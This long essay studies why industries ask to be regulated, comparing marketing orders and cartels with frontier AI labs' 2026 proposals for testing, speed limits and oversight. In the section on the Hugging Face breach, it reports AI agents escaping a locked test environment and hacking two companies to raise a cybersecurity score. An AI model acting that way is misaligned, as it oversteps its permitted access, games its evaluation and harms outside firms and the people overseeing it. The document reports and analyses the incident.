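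USDA's *Nectarines and Fresh Peaches Grown in California; Termination of Marketing Order 916* (2011) attributes the orders' declining usefulness to two changes: many customers had begun setting their own quality standards, and small farms had merged into larger companies that paid for their own research and promotion. The department had already revised the orders after weak votes in 2003, and in the final years only firms that wanted to use the "California Well Matured" label had to have their fruit inspected. When the department proposed ending the orders, nobody commented. By contrast, 94 percent of pear growers voted to keep an order whose rules had been suspended since 1994, which suggests that producers will readily support a rule that costs them nothing.

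These figures probably overstate how long a typical order lasts. Johnson and colleagues did not track orders that ended before 1974, and their sources may omit some that began and ended between government reports. About a fifth of the orders also allowed limits on how much growers sold, so some growers may have cared more about higher prices than about quality when they voted.

### Why a law should outlast a secret price agreement

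Cartels, in which competitors secretly agree to fix prices or divide up customers, also struggle to hold together. Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. These cartels lasted 8.1 years on average, and half lasted 7 years or less. Levenstein and Suslow (2006), in *What Determines Cartel Success?*, reviewed a wider range of studies and found that cartels lasted about five years on average, though many collapsed in less than a year.

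A legal standard should last longer than a cartel. Nearly 80 percent of the 81 cartels ended when competition authorities intervened, which is not a danger for a standard set by law. About a sixth broke up before any intervention because members cheated or outside producers grew. China's share of the world market for vitamin B6, for example, rose from 3 percent in 1991 to 48 percent in 1993, and the cartel's members abandoned it. A law can bind such newcomers, including importers if it covers them. A firm can also leave a cartel or confess to it, but has to persuade a legislature to change a law it dislikes.

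Levenstein and Suslow also found that cartels were much less likely to break up if they had agreed in advance to compensate members whose sales fell short. Cartels that retaliated against members who cheated were more likely to collapse. A coalition seeking a law may also last longer if it compensates the members who lose most, as the egg producers tried to do with their long transition.

The gap between 7 years for cartels and about 50 for marketing orders is too large to dismiss, but both figures are imperfect measures of duration. *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* notes that, by most estimates, authorities uncover only 10 to 33 percent of cartels. Very short cartels are especially likely to escape notice, and some other undetected cartels may have lasted longer than those caught.

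### The cases compared

Successful requests are over-represented among the nine cases below, because a request that becomes law leaves statutes, court cases and sales figures to study, while one that fails in committee may leave only a few press releases. The egg bill is the only outright failure here, and it drew attention because the two sides had been such bitter opponents. The table therefore cannot show how often producers who ask for regulation get it, and it probably makes their coalitions look more durable than they usually are. Even so, six of the nine coalitions had a serious split before the law passed or within six years afterwards.

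| Case | Request | Law | First serious split | Present state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German credit cooperatives | 1860s or 1870s | 1889 | After 1889, over each other's standards | Associations merged in the 1920s |
| Danish butter | 1903 | 1906 | 1910, dairies against the ministry | Compulsory mark ended in 1991; mark survives on Lurpak |
| French wine | 1893 | 1905, 1907 and 1935 | 1911, over the boundaries of Champagne | Controlled appellations still in use |
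| American food and drugs | By 1892 | 1906 | Before the law, between rival food and whiskey makers | Replaced by a new law in 1938 |
| California peaches and nectarines | Not known | 1939 and 1958 (marketing orders) | 2003, weak votes to continue | Ended in 2011 |
| American organic food | 1989 | 1990 | 2005, over synthetic ingredients | In force, with continuing disputes |
| American toys | 2007 | 2008 | 2009, over Mattel's own laboratories | In force, eased for very small makers in 2011 |
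| American fresh produce | 2007 | 2011 | 2010, over the small-farm exemption | In force, with water rules still taking effect |
| American eggs | 2011 | None | 2011, small producers against the pact | Abandoned in 2014 |

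## Whether AI labs share a reputation

Frontier AI labs, the companies that train the most capable AI models, differ from dairies and organic growers because their customers know which company made the product. Someone who gets a bad answer from ChatGPT can blame OpenAI, which makes it, and switch to Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. A careful lab therefore has little reason to want rules for careless labs just to protect its reputation with customers. But voters and legislators may not distinguish between labs, and a lab may also want rules for reasons other than reputation.

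### Few labs with famous names

In the earlier example, each of the ten firms kept only a tenth of the reward for improving its product. Five AI labs would each keep a fifth if customers could not tell them apart, but customers can, so each lab keeps far more.

Customers can also check much of a model's quality for themselves. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that public rankings compare how often models invent facts, and that reviewers report unreliable code. Competition already pushes labs to fix such faults. Business customers have a harder time judging quality, because a model used throughout a company may have effects they cannot foresee. But some AI sellers now promise to cover customers' legal costs, and insurers have begun to sell policies against AI errors. Trout, who works for one of these insurers, thinks this weakens the case for government intervention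 on ordinary faults.

Protection against rare disasters is a credence good, meaning that customers cannot judge its quality even after buying it. Someone can use a model every day without learning whether it would help a criminal make a biological weapon. After a disaster, though, customers would usually learn whose model was responsible.

When Volkswagen was caught cheating on emissions tests, famous names did not fully protect other German carmakers from the damage. People might suspect AI labs of sharing a rival's fault more readily than they suspected carmakers, since the labs all train very large neural networks by broadly similar methods. How much one lab's failure hurts another would then depend on how similar people think their models are.

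### When one AI fails, do people distrust the others?

Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023), in *Algorithmic Transference*, ran 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about mistakes by government computer systems. In one, 205 people read a news story about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care the state had cut from 56 hours a week to 32. Half read that an algorithm had made the decision, and half that a person had. The first group then rated how likely an algorithm doing the same job in Kentucky was to make a mistake, and the second group rated a person doing that job. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. Across the main experiments, the gap between the algorithm and the person was between a third and two thirds of a standard deviation, a small to medium effect.

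Participants thought algorithms were more alike than people are, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap. Technology workers showed the same pattern, and people who scored well on a test of AI knowledge were no less prone to it. But the gap nearly vanished when the researchers told participants that states used different contractors and that their systems had little in common. The other algorithm's rating fell from 5.28 to 4.64, close to the 4.45 for a person. If a lab could persuade people that its models differ from its rivals', it might therefore protect itself at a lower cost than through a law.

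Longoni and colleagues also tested brands. After reading about a failure, 299 participants on average rated another algorithm 5.14, another person 4.46 and another brand 4.21. Blame spread less between brands than between algorithms, which is favorable for labs with well-known names. However, participants mostly assumed that people had made the brand's mistake. A failure by OpenAI's model is a failure of both a brand and an algorithm, and the experiment does not show whether people would notice the brand or the algorithm more.

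All of Longoni and colleagues' participants read about a failure, so the experiments could not measure how much the news itself lowered trust. *The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2024) included a comparison group. In its first experiment, 720 people read about a chatbot or human office assistant that either did its job normally or deliberately downloaded malicious software as an excuse for falling behind. They then rated from 1 to 7 how likely assistants of that kind were to behave immorally. The misconduct raised the rating from 2.74 to 3.93 for chatbot assistants and from 2.67 to 3.49 for human assistants. The difference between the two increases was not statistically significant.

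In the second experiment, the assistant was named Ezal, and 684 people answered questions about all AIs and all humans. Ezal's misconduct raised the rating of AIs from 2.51 to 3.61 when Ezal was an AI, but raised the rating of humans only from 4.05 to 4.15 when Ezal was human. Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as much the same.

The rating of AIs in general moved about 40 percent as far as Ezal's own rating. If a scandal cost each of a lab's four rivals 40 percent of what it cost the lab, the rivals together would lose 1.6 times as much as the lab, even though everyone knew who was to blame. Real sales are unlikely to follow questionnaire ratings so closely, and the rivals would also win some of the lab's customers.

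Later work mostly supports this. *Once One Fails, All Are Suspect* (2026) reports four experiments in which people generalised from an AI's error more than from a person's, apparently because they think AI is inflexible and cannot learn from its mistakes. According to *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026), *One Bad Apple* (2024) found that one algorithm's poor performance made people less willing to use unrelated ones.

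In an experiment by Biswas and colleagues, 240 people used a single simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. If someone's estimate of the AI's accuracy was 10 points higher at the end of one task, their estimate at the start of the next was 3 to 4 points higher. A lab whose AI fails at one task therefore damages its own reputation in others, which gives it a reason to be careful even without a law.

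These studies asked people about unnamed or simulated systems, often minutes after describing a failure to them. Customers choosing between ChatGPT and Claude see two names and may have used both, so the experiments are better evidence about citizens who hear of AI mainly in the news than about customers.

### Audiences that judge the labs together

Many people dislike AI in general. Roser (2026) compared five surveys in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* and found more negative than positive views in every one. In the Pew Research Center survey, 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI and 9 percent were more excited than concerned. According to YouGov's *How do attitudes towards AI companies compare to other industries?*, most Britons have a negative opinion of AI companies, although tobacco and gambling companies are far more unpopular.

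Towns can refuse the data centres that every lab needs. ABC News' *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* (2026) reports a national poll from October. A resident who opposes a data centre may not know or care which lab will use it. But people also object to data centres because of electricity bills or noise, and a rule that made AI models safer would not fix either problem.

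Insurers can judge each lab separately better than the public can, because they can inspect a lab and base its premium on what they find, as the nuclear utilities' insurer did with its members. But the AI industry has had no major accident, so insurers have little evidence for pricing the risk of one. The policies on sale when Trout wrote covered only small and medium accidents, which are also the ones customers can most easily blame on a single lab.

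Legislators usually regulate an industry as a whole, so one company's disaster can bring rules for all of them. Trout compares AI with nuclear power, where the backlash after an accident reached operators that had done nothing wrong. Japan shut down nearly all its reactors for several years after the Fukushima accident in 2011, and accidents abroad strengthened successful campaigns against nuclear power in Germany and Switzerland. American operators understood this danger, and when the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer and embarrassing facts began to emerge, other plant owners pressed the two to settle.

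The innocent operators suffered because voters and governments turned against the technology, not because electricity customers confused one power station with another. If AI labs share a reputation, an accident at one lab would probably hurt the others in the same way, by threatening their permission to operate more than their sales. No AI accident has yet been bad enough to test this fully, but the incidents of 2026 give some indication.

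### The breach of Hugging Face

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents, models that carry out tasks by themselves, had escaped from a locked testing environment and reached the internet. They then hacked into at least two other companies, Modal Labs and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, the agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test. OpenAI paused its model training as a result. If the labs share a reputation, the news should have hurt Anthropic and Google as well.

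The polls do not show a clear effect from the disclosure. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) found that 42 percent of Americans viewed AI favourably and 51 percent unfavourably in September. By early October it was 46 to 45, so opinion was improving about ten weeks after the disclosure. Opinion may have fallen in July and recovered, or the breach may have made little impression on people who were already hostile. Navigator Research's *Americans are Concerned by AI, But Still Use It* (2026) found that voters disliked AI companies and their leaders, in a poll that seems to date from about three weeks before the disclosure.

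These polls are also thin evidence on who got the blame, because their questions group the labs together. YouGov's *How trustworthy, in general, do you rate the leaders* (2026), for example, asked Americans in November about the leaders of "major AI companies". Someone who distrusts OpenAI but admires Anthropic could not say so in their answer. Ratings of each lab from before and after 21 July would be needed to tell whether the labs lost reputation together or only one of them did.

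Sales would be a stronger test. A study like the one of the toy recalls could compare what business customers spent with each lab before and after the breach. In September, Anthropic had been profitable for two consecutive quarters and was ahead of OpenAI, according to *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026). That would be consistent with customers leaving OpenAI for a competitor they trusted more, but Karpf does not connect Anthropic's success with the breach, and Anthropic may have been gaining anyway. Share prices are of limited use because Anthropic was still preparing to sell shares to the public, and a fall in the shares of a company like Google could have many causes besides another lab's security failure.

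Lawmakers responded both to OpenAI and to the industry as a whole. ABC News' *Tech CEOs call for AI regulation* (2026) reports that Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, opened an investigation into OpenAI alone in early September. Democrats in Congress were pressing for a stronger response to AI generally, while President Trump dismissed efforts to limit AI as a "conspiracy". The breach was one of several causes of this debate, and by mid-September it had not led Congress to pass a law that would burden other labs.

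On 7 April Anthropic revealed that its unreleased model Claude Mythos could find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed for nearly two decades. Axios reports that the news pushed the Trump administration into acting as a gatekeeper for the industry. One lab's news therefore affected how the government treated the others, though the cause was the model's capabilities rather than carelessness by Anthropic.

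OpenAI's reaction does not fit the usual story of careful firms asking for a law to stop careless ones. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said after the breach that he had discussed the need to slow AI development with White House officials. A company that has lost public trust may hope that a law will restore it. It may also think that it can be more careful only if its competitors have to be.

### Harm to people who are not customers

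Bad butter and contaminated spinach harm the people who buy or eat them, but AI can also harm outsiders. Hugging Face and Modal Labs were harmed by a test they had no part in, and many of the worst harms that experts fear from AI, such as an engineered disease or an attack on a power grid, would fall mostly on people who never chose the product.

A buyer pays more for butter that is less likely to be rancid, but has little reason to pay more for a model that is less likely to hurt strangers. This is true even when every customer knows who made the model and how safe it is. The ten firms in the earlier example had no reason to ask for a standard that buyers did not value. If the main purpose of a rule on AI is to protect strangers, the labs' customers will not reward them for supporting it.

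Lawsuits could make the labs pay, but a company cannot pay out more than it owns, and Trout estimates that commercial insurers could cover at most about $20 billion. Trout therefore expects labs to neglect rare disasters even while they compete to fix everyday errors. As evidence, Trout cites reports of labs rushing tests for dangerous abilities or releasing models before finishing the tests. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70 percent wanted safety research to have higher priority. The survey is only weak evidence for this neglect, because researchers might want more work on their own subject whatever the labs were doing.

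### The race

A lab that spends more time on safety may lose customers, investors and staff to one that does not. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition asking the US government to support an international system for slowing AI development. Axios reports that signatories from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta said no lab could slow down alone because of "intense competitive pressure". Karpf, who distrusts the labs' proposals, agrees with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that commercial incentives can cause a race to the bottom.

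Suppose two labs compete for business worth 100. They split it equally if both race or both slow down, but a lab that races alone gets 80. Each lab that races also risks an accident that would damage the whole industry, with an expected cost of 10 to each lab, including one that was careful.

| | Lab B slows down | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| Lab A slows down | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 10, B earns 70 |
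| Lab A races | A earns 70, B earns 10 | A earns 30, B earns 30 |

Lab A earns 20 more by racing whatever lab B does, and the same is true of B. Both therefore race and earn 30 each, although each would earn 50 if both slowed down. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A law that fined a racing lab more than 20 would solve it, and both labs would be better off.

AI labs could want binding rules even if they did not share a reputation. If an accident harmed only the lab that caused it, a lab racing alone would still earn 70, and its careful rival would earn 20. Both would earn 40 if they both raced and 50 if they both slowed down. Each lab would still do better by racing, whatever the other did, so both would gain from a law that made them slow down.

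The dilemma does require that a lab lose enough business by slowing down alone. In the table, a lab that races alone gains an extra 30 and loses 10. If it gained less than 10, both labs would choose to slow down and need no law. Trout gives reasons to think the loss from slowing down alone would be large. Many labs are start-ups that spend far more than they earn, so one that stalled might lose its investors and have to close or sell itself. Their leaders also seem to believe that whoever first builds an AI of human ability or better will gain a lasting advantage. OpenAI's pause after the breach shows that a lab can stop training alone for a time, but a short pause after an emergency loses a lab much less business than a permanent commitment to move slowly would.

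If the two labs face the same choice every year, they may keep a promise to slow down without a law. A lab that breaks the promise gains 20 in the first year, but if its rival then races every year, it loses 20 in each later year. The lab therefore loses overall if it values next year's money at more than half of this year's. This holds only if each lab can see whether the other is keeping its promise and one year's lead can't settle the contest for good.

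The table also assumes that an accident harms the labs themselves. If it harmed only outsiders, each lab would earn 50 whether both raced or both slowed down, so a law would not raise their profits. They might still want one because racing is expensive, or because their managers do not want to harm people. The 10 in the table could stand for lost business or for a manager's conscience, and a lab's request for rules would look the same either way.

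Labs would need rules even if they all meant well. Trout describes the "unilateralist's curse", in which several well-meaning groups each decide whether something is safe to release, and the group that most underestimates the danger decides for everyone. If each of five labs had a 5 percent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model to be safe, and their mistakes were independent, the chance that at least one would release such a model would be about 23 percent. With ten labs, it would be about 40 percent. Careful labs would therefore have a reason to want outside checks on everyone, including themselves.

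Labs that are behind have less reason than the leader to support a slowdown. If a general slowdown locked in each lab's current share of the business, a lab with less than 30 of the 100 in the table would do better by racing and hoping to catch up. Karpf argues that Amodei's proposals suit Anthropic, which was winning in September. But Altman and Elon Musk, who runs the rival lab xAI, also responded favourably to the proposals, which is hard to explain if they only protected Anthropic's lead.

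Foreign labs could also remove the gain from such a law. Suppose a Chinese lab outside the law took customers from the two labs in the table only if they slowed down. The two labs would still gain from the law as long as the Chinese lab took less than 40 of the 100. If it took more, each would earn less than the 30 it would get from racing. Axios reports that American labs and policymakers fear that slowing down alone would hand the lead to China. That fear gives an American lab a reason to support a rule that also binds its foreign competitors and to oppose one that binds only American labs.

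## What AI labs have asked governments to require

On 16 May 2023, less than six months after ChatGPT's release, Sam Altman asked a US Senate subcommittee to create a federal agency to license the most capable AI models, with the power to withdraw licences from labs that broke safety standards. He did not want licensing to slow down small companies, researchers or makers of open models, which anyone can download and adapt. Congress did not create the agency. In 2026 the labs asked for much more specific rules, though one of them asked for weaker rules in private than in public.

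### Testing before release

In his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei explains why Anthropic had until then asked for less regulation than Altman had. In 2023 and 2024 the company thought any safety rules would probably miss the real risks, because nobody yet knew what form those risks would take. It therefore supported laws requiring labs to disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents, and California, New York and Illinois passed such laws. By June 2026 Amodei thought the risks were clear enough for binding rules.

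Anthropic's proposal was modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration, which must approve an aircraft design before airlines can fly it. An outside body would test each frontier model for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of human control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse a release that posed unacceptable risks. Fines would depend on a company's worldwide revenue and rise with repeated violations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments*.

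The framework (Anthropic, 2026) would bind only companies that develop models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations and that either earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic would certainly be one of them, since in August it was on course for $65 billion in annual revenue, according to *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (Kahn, 2026). It already published reports on its models' risks, so the testing might not cost it much more. The power to block a release could cost it far more, because a lab earns nothing from a model it cannot sell or use.

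OpenAI had published its own framework eight days earlier. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a think tank, found that the framework specified pre-emption, in which a national law overrides state laws, far more fully than how to measure danger, where to set the thresholds or who would do the assessing. Pre-emption would save OpenAI money, and that part was nearly ready, but policymakers would have to work out most of the rest. The difference may not have been deliberate, since it is much easier to write a clause that overrides state laws than to define a dangerous model.

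### The draft bill of October

On 16 October Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. An Anthropic spokesperson said the bill represented the June framework, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). But it would have made it harder to block a model than the June essay had suggested.

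Under Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill, the government could act only against a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court to block a model, and no other agency could suspend it.

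The June essay proposed that a government agency, or private organisations authorised and inspected by the government, should do the testing. Under the October bill, evaluators would only have to register with the Commerce Department. The labs could pay them as long as the payment did not depend on the result, and they would have to report an imminent danger within 72 hours. The bill would also have overridden state laws on disclosure, outside evaluation and incident reporting, but not those on child safety or civil rights.

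*Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) compared Anthropic's draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill introduced in July. Both bills required outside evaluators and overrode state laws on frontier AI. But the FRONTIER Act set standards for the evaluators, whereas Anthropic's bill let them certify themselves. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, predicted that they would compete to offer the "least bothersome audits" at the lowest price. Banks shopped for credit ratings in much the same way before 2008. A ban on paying for a particular result does not prevent such shopping, because a lab that dislikes one evaluator can hire a more lenient one next time.

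Critics also objected to how the court would decide. It would not have to defer to the Commerce Department or the evaluators, and it would have to consider how blocking a model would harm the lab, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode pointed out that the bill did not require the court to consider the harm from leaving the model on sale. State legislatures and courts would lose the power to suspend a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thought the bill would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it already was. The Commerce Department could never set standards for evaluators or for safe models, so only Congress could tighten the rules.

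Hashim thought the draft was better than the FRONTIER Act on security inside the labs, models that escape containment and automated AI research. He attributed its weaknesses partly to Anthropic's business interests and partly to the company's experience of an administration that had targeted it. The second explanation is plausible, because the June essay had already included a request for protection against political favouritism. A company that expects officials to abuse a power to block its products may want a court to control that power, even if it sincerely wants dangerous models off the market. That concern explains the self-certified evaluators less well, because officials gain much less power over a lab by licensing evaluators than by blocking its models.

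Anthropic promised to revise the pre-emption clause, which its head of federal affairs called "not precise enough". On 7 December Amodei said staff had written the text after requests from some congressional offices and had gone beyond their task. He had not read it, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic CEO Says Team Turned AI Framework Into Federal Legislative Text* (2026).

### The proposals of 30 November

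By then Amodei had asked publicly for something much stricter. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed a federal law based on five principles, which Stanton (2026) describes in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*:

1. A lab would assess the risks whenever it began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
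2. Government agencies, or outside organisations they license, would test every frontier model. The government could block a model's release, its training or its use inside the lab.
3. Outside evaluators would work inside each lab with roughly the same access as employees.
4. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. For example, a lab might have to wait before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.
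5. The law would also limit how fast AI capabilities advance across the industry.

The principles reversed much of the October draft. They required licensed evaluators and let officials block a model through an administrative process. Amodei also wanted to let states go further than federal law in most areas, and he opposed any weakening of companies' liability for the harm they cause. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, strongly agreed with both positions, although he considers Anthropic's safety standards "woefully inadequate".

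The power to stop a lab from using its own model matters because a model can escape, or speed up research, before the lab sells it. *The FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, which excludes internal use.

Anthropic had begun to follow some of these principles voluntarily. It was working with embedded evaluators and had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that it had also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. It had moved dozens of technical staff from building more capable models to safety and security, and was moving more than 100 others. Amodei said American labs are rarely more than a few months apart. A six-week delay uses up nearly half of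 a three-month lead.

Anthropic had also begun waiting 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on its successors. Amodei suggested that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to *AI leaders beg* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026). That is four to six times as long as Anthropic's voluntary wait, and a lab that adopted it alone could lose a three-month lead with a single model. The difference suggests that Anthropic will accept a much longer delay if its competitors have to wait too. Anthropic would also give up a recent advantage, since it had said weeks earlier that AI was dramatically speeding up its own research.

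On the same day, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, which argues for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Labs would have to prove that their safeguards worked before they passed each limit. The leading lab would face this burden first, while a lab far behind might not face it for years. OpenAI had already paused training for two weeks and tightened its security after the Hugging Face breach. It described the limits as a starting point for shared standards, which labs could adopt by agreement without a law.

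Google DeepMind and Microsoft were much less specific. Demis Hassabis, the co-founder and chair of Google DeepMind, endorsed a call by the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, for a global pact on the principle that humans must always control AI. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI business, said that week that there was "no path forward without regulation". Neither man proposed a specific duty, so it is unclear whom the rules would bind or what they would cost. Google might find a speed limit expensive, since a day earlier DeepMind had credited self-improving AI for a leap in the performance of its Gemini models.

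### Rules already in force in Europe

The labs already face binding rules in the European Union. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if it took more than 10²⁵ operations to train, the same threshold that Anthropic later proposed. Since August 2025 developers of such models have had to assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to inspect models, restrict their sale and fine a developer up to 3 percent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Amodei's proposals would go further, because the Act does not require a lab to get approval before it releases a model.

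In 2025 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft signed the European Commission's code of practice, which sets out one way to comply with the EU's AI Act. Google signed but warned that the rules could slow the development of AI in Europe, and Meta refused to sign. OpenAI's Sam Altman had asked the Senate for licensing in 2023, but when a senator asked him in May 2025 about the United States adopting a heavy-handed, European-style system of prior approval, he said it would be "disastrous."

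Labs that sell in Europe already pay for risk assessments and incident reports there, so similar American duties would cost them little. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that the strictest state bills failed, while modest ones that mirrored the industry's existing practice became law. A lab's support for such low-cost rules is therefore weak evidence that it would accept expensive ones.

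### Would the rules burden smaller rivals?

David Sacks, a venture capitalist who co-chairs the president's science and technology council, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". He argues that big labs can afford the fixed costs of testing and inspection, but the many companies that make small custom models for businesses cannot. Amodei replied in August that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier labs and favour smaller competitors. He pointed out that many of the rules it had supported exempted companies with low revenue or low spending on training.

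Suppose testing and inspection cost every covered company $50 million a year. That would be less than a tenth of 1 percent of Anthropic's expected revenue of $65 billion, but 10 percent of the revenue of a company that earned $500 million. A start-up below Anthropic's thresholds would pay nothing. Anthropic's July 2025 proposal, which required only disclosure, had a revenue threshold of about $100 million, as PPC Land reported in *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Anthropic has since raised the threshold to $500 million, which a lab that wanted to burden start-ups would have had no reason to do.

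Sacks objects mainly to the proposed compute threshold of 10²⁵ operations. Leading models take about 10²⁷ operations to train, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), so the threshold would also cover models trained with a hundredth of that compute. California's 2025 law set its threshold at 10²⁶. Sacks said in October that some ideas in Anthropic's bill "could be reasonable if limited to true frontier companies", but that the bill would eventually affect most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

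Sacks's charge is weak for small start-ups, because the second condition in the June framework would exempt them, even if they trained a large model, until they earned $500 million a year or spent $1 billion on research. It is stronger for medium-sized labs that might challenge the leaders, because a lab that had just passed either figure would pay the same fixed costs as a company many times its size. Charging each lab for the tests in proportion to its revenue would remove most of this disadvantage.

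Safety advocates give a different reply, that small models can be dangerous too, especially those that people can download and alter. It is hard to argue this while also defending the rules on the grounds that they exempt small developers. Large produce growers raised the same problem when Congress exempted small farms, since an outbreak can start on a farm of any size. Anthropic's framework allows for a future threshold based on what a model can do, because dangerous models may become cheaper to train. Such a threshold could cover a dangerous small model, but if regulators drew it too broadly it would also burden harmless cheap models that take customers from the big labs.

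The other tests of whether the labs are trying to hurt rivals give mixed results. The proposals deal with a real hidden danger, since customers cannot tell whether a model would help someone build a biological weapon. A speed limit would delay better models that customers want, which would normally suggest that the labs were trying to hurt rivals. But its main purpose is to protect people who are not customers, so customers' wishes do not show whether the delay is worthwhile.

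Amodei's measures against foreign competitors look more self-interested. While American labs slow down, he wants the government to block exports of advanced chips to China, stop Chinese companies from using data centres remotely, and crack down on "distillation" (training a cheaper model on a stronger one's answers). He says these measures would keep China from catching up, but they would also protect Anthropic from cheap imitations that pose no danger. Without them, though, a slowdown might let Chinese labs take the lead.

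### Capture that weakens the rules

Sacks fears that the labs will get rules that are too strict, but many researchers worry that the rules will be too lax. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, interviewed 17 AI policy experts, who were mainly concerned that capture would lead to weak regulation, no regulation or an emphasis on the wrong goals. The channel of influence they named most often was agenda-setting. The criticisms of the October bill and of OpenAI's framework, both from 2026, fit this pattern, since in each case the company wrote a first draft that left out or weakened the costly parts.

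Karpf doubts that any lab should design the rules, even if its chief executive is sincere. He notes that Anthropic was promoting a potential $30 trillion market to investors while Amodei called for restraint. Kahn is less worried about licensing and argues that it doesn't necessarily lead to capture, because many industries thrive under safety rules. Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, since a rule can be expensive for a medium-sized competitor and still do little to stop a dangerous model.

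### Which motives fit

The five motives for requesting regulation fit the labs' proposals to different degrees.

| Request | Motive that fits best | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Altman's licensing plan, 2023 | Unclear | Too brief to show what it would have cost OpenAI |
| OpenAI's framework, 2026 | One rule in place of many | Pre-emption may simply have been the easiest part to write |
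| Anthropic's framework, June 2026 | Binding competitors to the same cost | Anthropic already did some of what it asked for |
| Anthropic's draft bill, October 2026 | One rule in place of many, and heading off harsher ones | Fear of political abuse may explain the limits on blocking |
| Amodei's five principles, November 2026 | Binding competitors to the same cost | Measures against distillation would also protect Anthropic's prices |
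| OpenAI's capability limits, November 2026 | Binding competitors to the same cost | They cost nothing until a lab reaches one |
| Google DeepMind's and Microsoft's statements | Unclear | Neither names a duty |

Protecting a shared reputation is not the best explanation for any of these requests. Amodei, whom Stanton quotes, argues for a law because one careless company could endanger the public even if most of the others were safe. This argument concerns harm to the public, not lost customers. A disaster would also threaten the labs' permission to operate, so he could want a law for both reasons.

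A lab's sacrifices before any law exists are better evidence of its motives than its essays. Anthropic gave something up through its delay and its paused releases, but outsiders cannot tell how much. EconoTimes reports that the investment firm Wedbush expected little near-term effect on Anthropic's revenue or computing costs. Anthropic may also recover what it lost from the delay if better security prevents a theft or an accident.

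Outsiders also cannot see most of what the labs send to legislators. The public learned of Anthropic's October draft only through a leak, and its terms were weaker than those in the essays published before and after it. Other labs may have circulated drafts that have not leaked, and these could be stricter or weaker than the labs' public positions.

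## How far the AI labs have kept together

Before Anthropic's leaked draft, OpenAI had also seemed to want weaker rules in legislation than in its public appeals. Altman asked the Senate for licensing in May 2023. A month later, Time magazine reported that in 2022 his company had urged European officials not to class general-purpose models such as GPT-3 as high-risk under the AI Act. The two positions are compatible, since licensing a few very capable models is different from putting heavy duties on every general-purpose one. But a position on a particular bill is better evidence of what a lab wants than a general appeal, because a bill specifies duties and penalties.

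### Positions on particular laws

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024. The bill covered new models that cost more than $100 million to train. Developers would have had to write a safety plan, hire outside auditors and be able to shut a model down, and the state could have sued them over a catastrophe. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it. OpenAI argued that such rules should come from Congress, and Meta feared the bill would harm open models. Anthropic asked for changes, got many of them, and told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs. Musk supported the bill, although xAI would have had to comply. More than 100 current and former employees of the big labs asked the governor to sign it, mostly against their employers' position. The governor vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

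Exactly a year later he signed SB 53, California's disclosure law. It sets fines of up to $1 million per violation, which is about eight minutes of Anthropic's expected revenue for 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, after negotiating changes that brought it closer to California's law and cut the maximum fine for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million.

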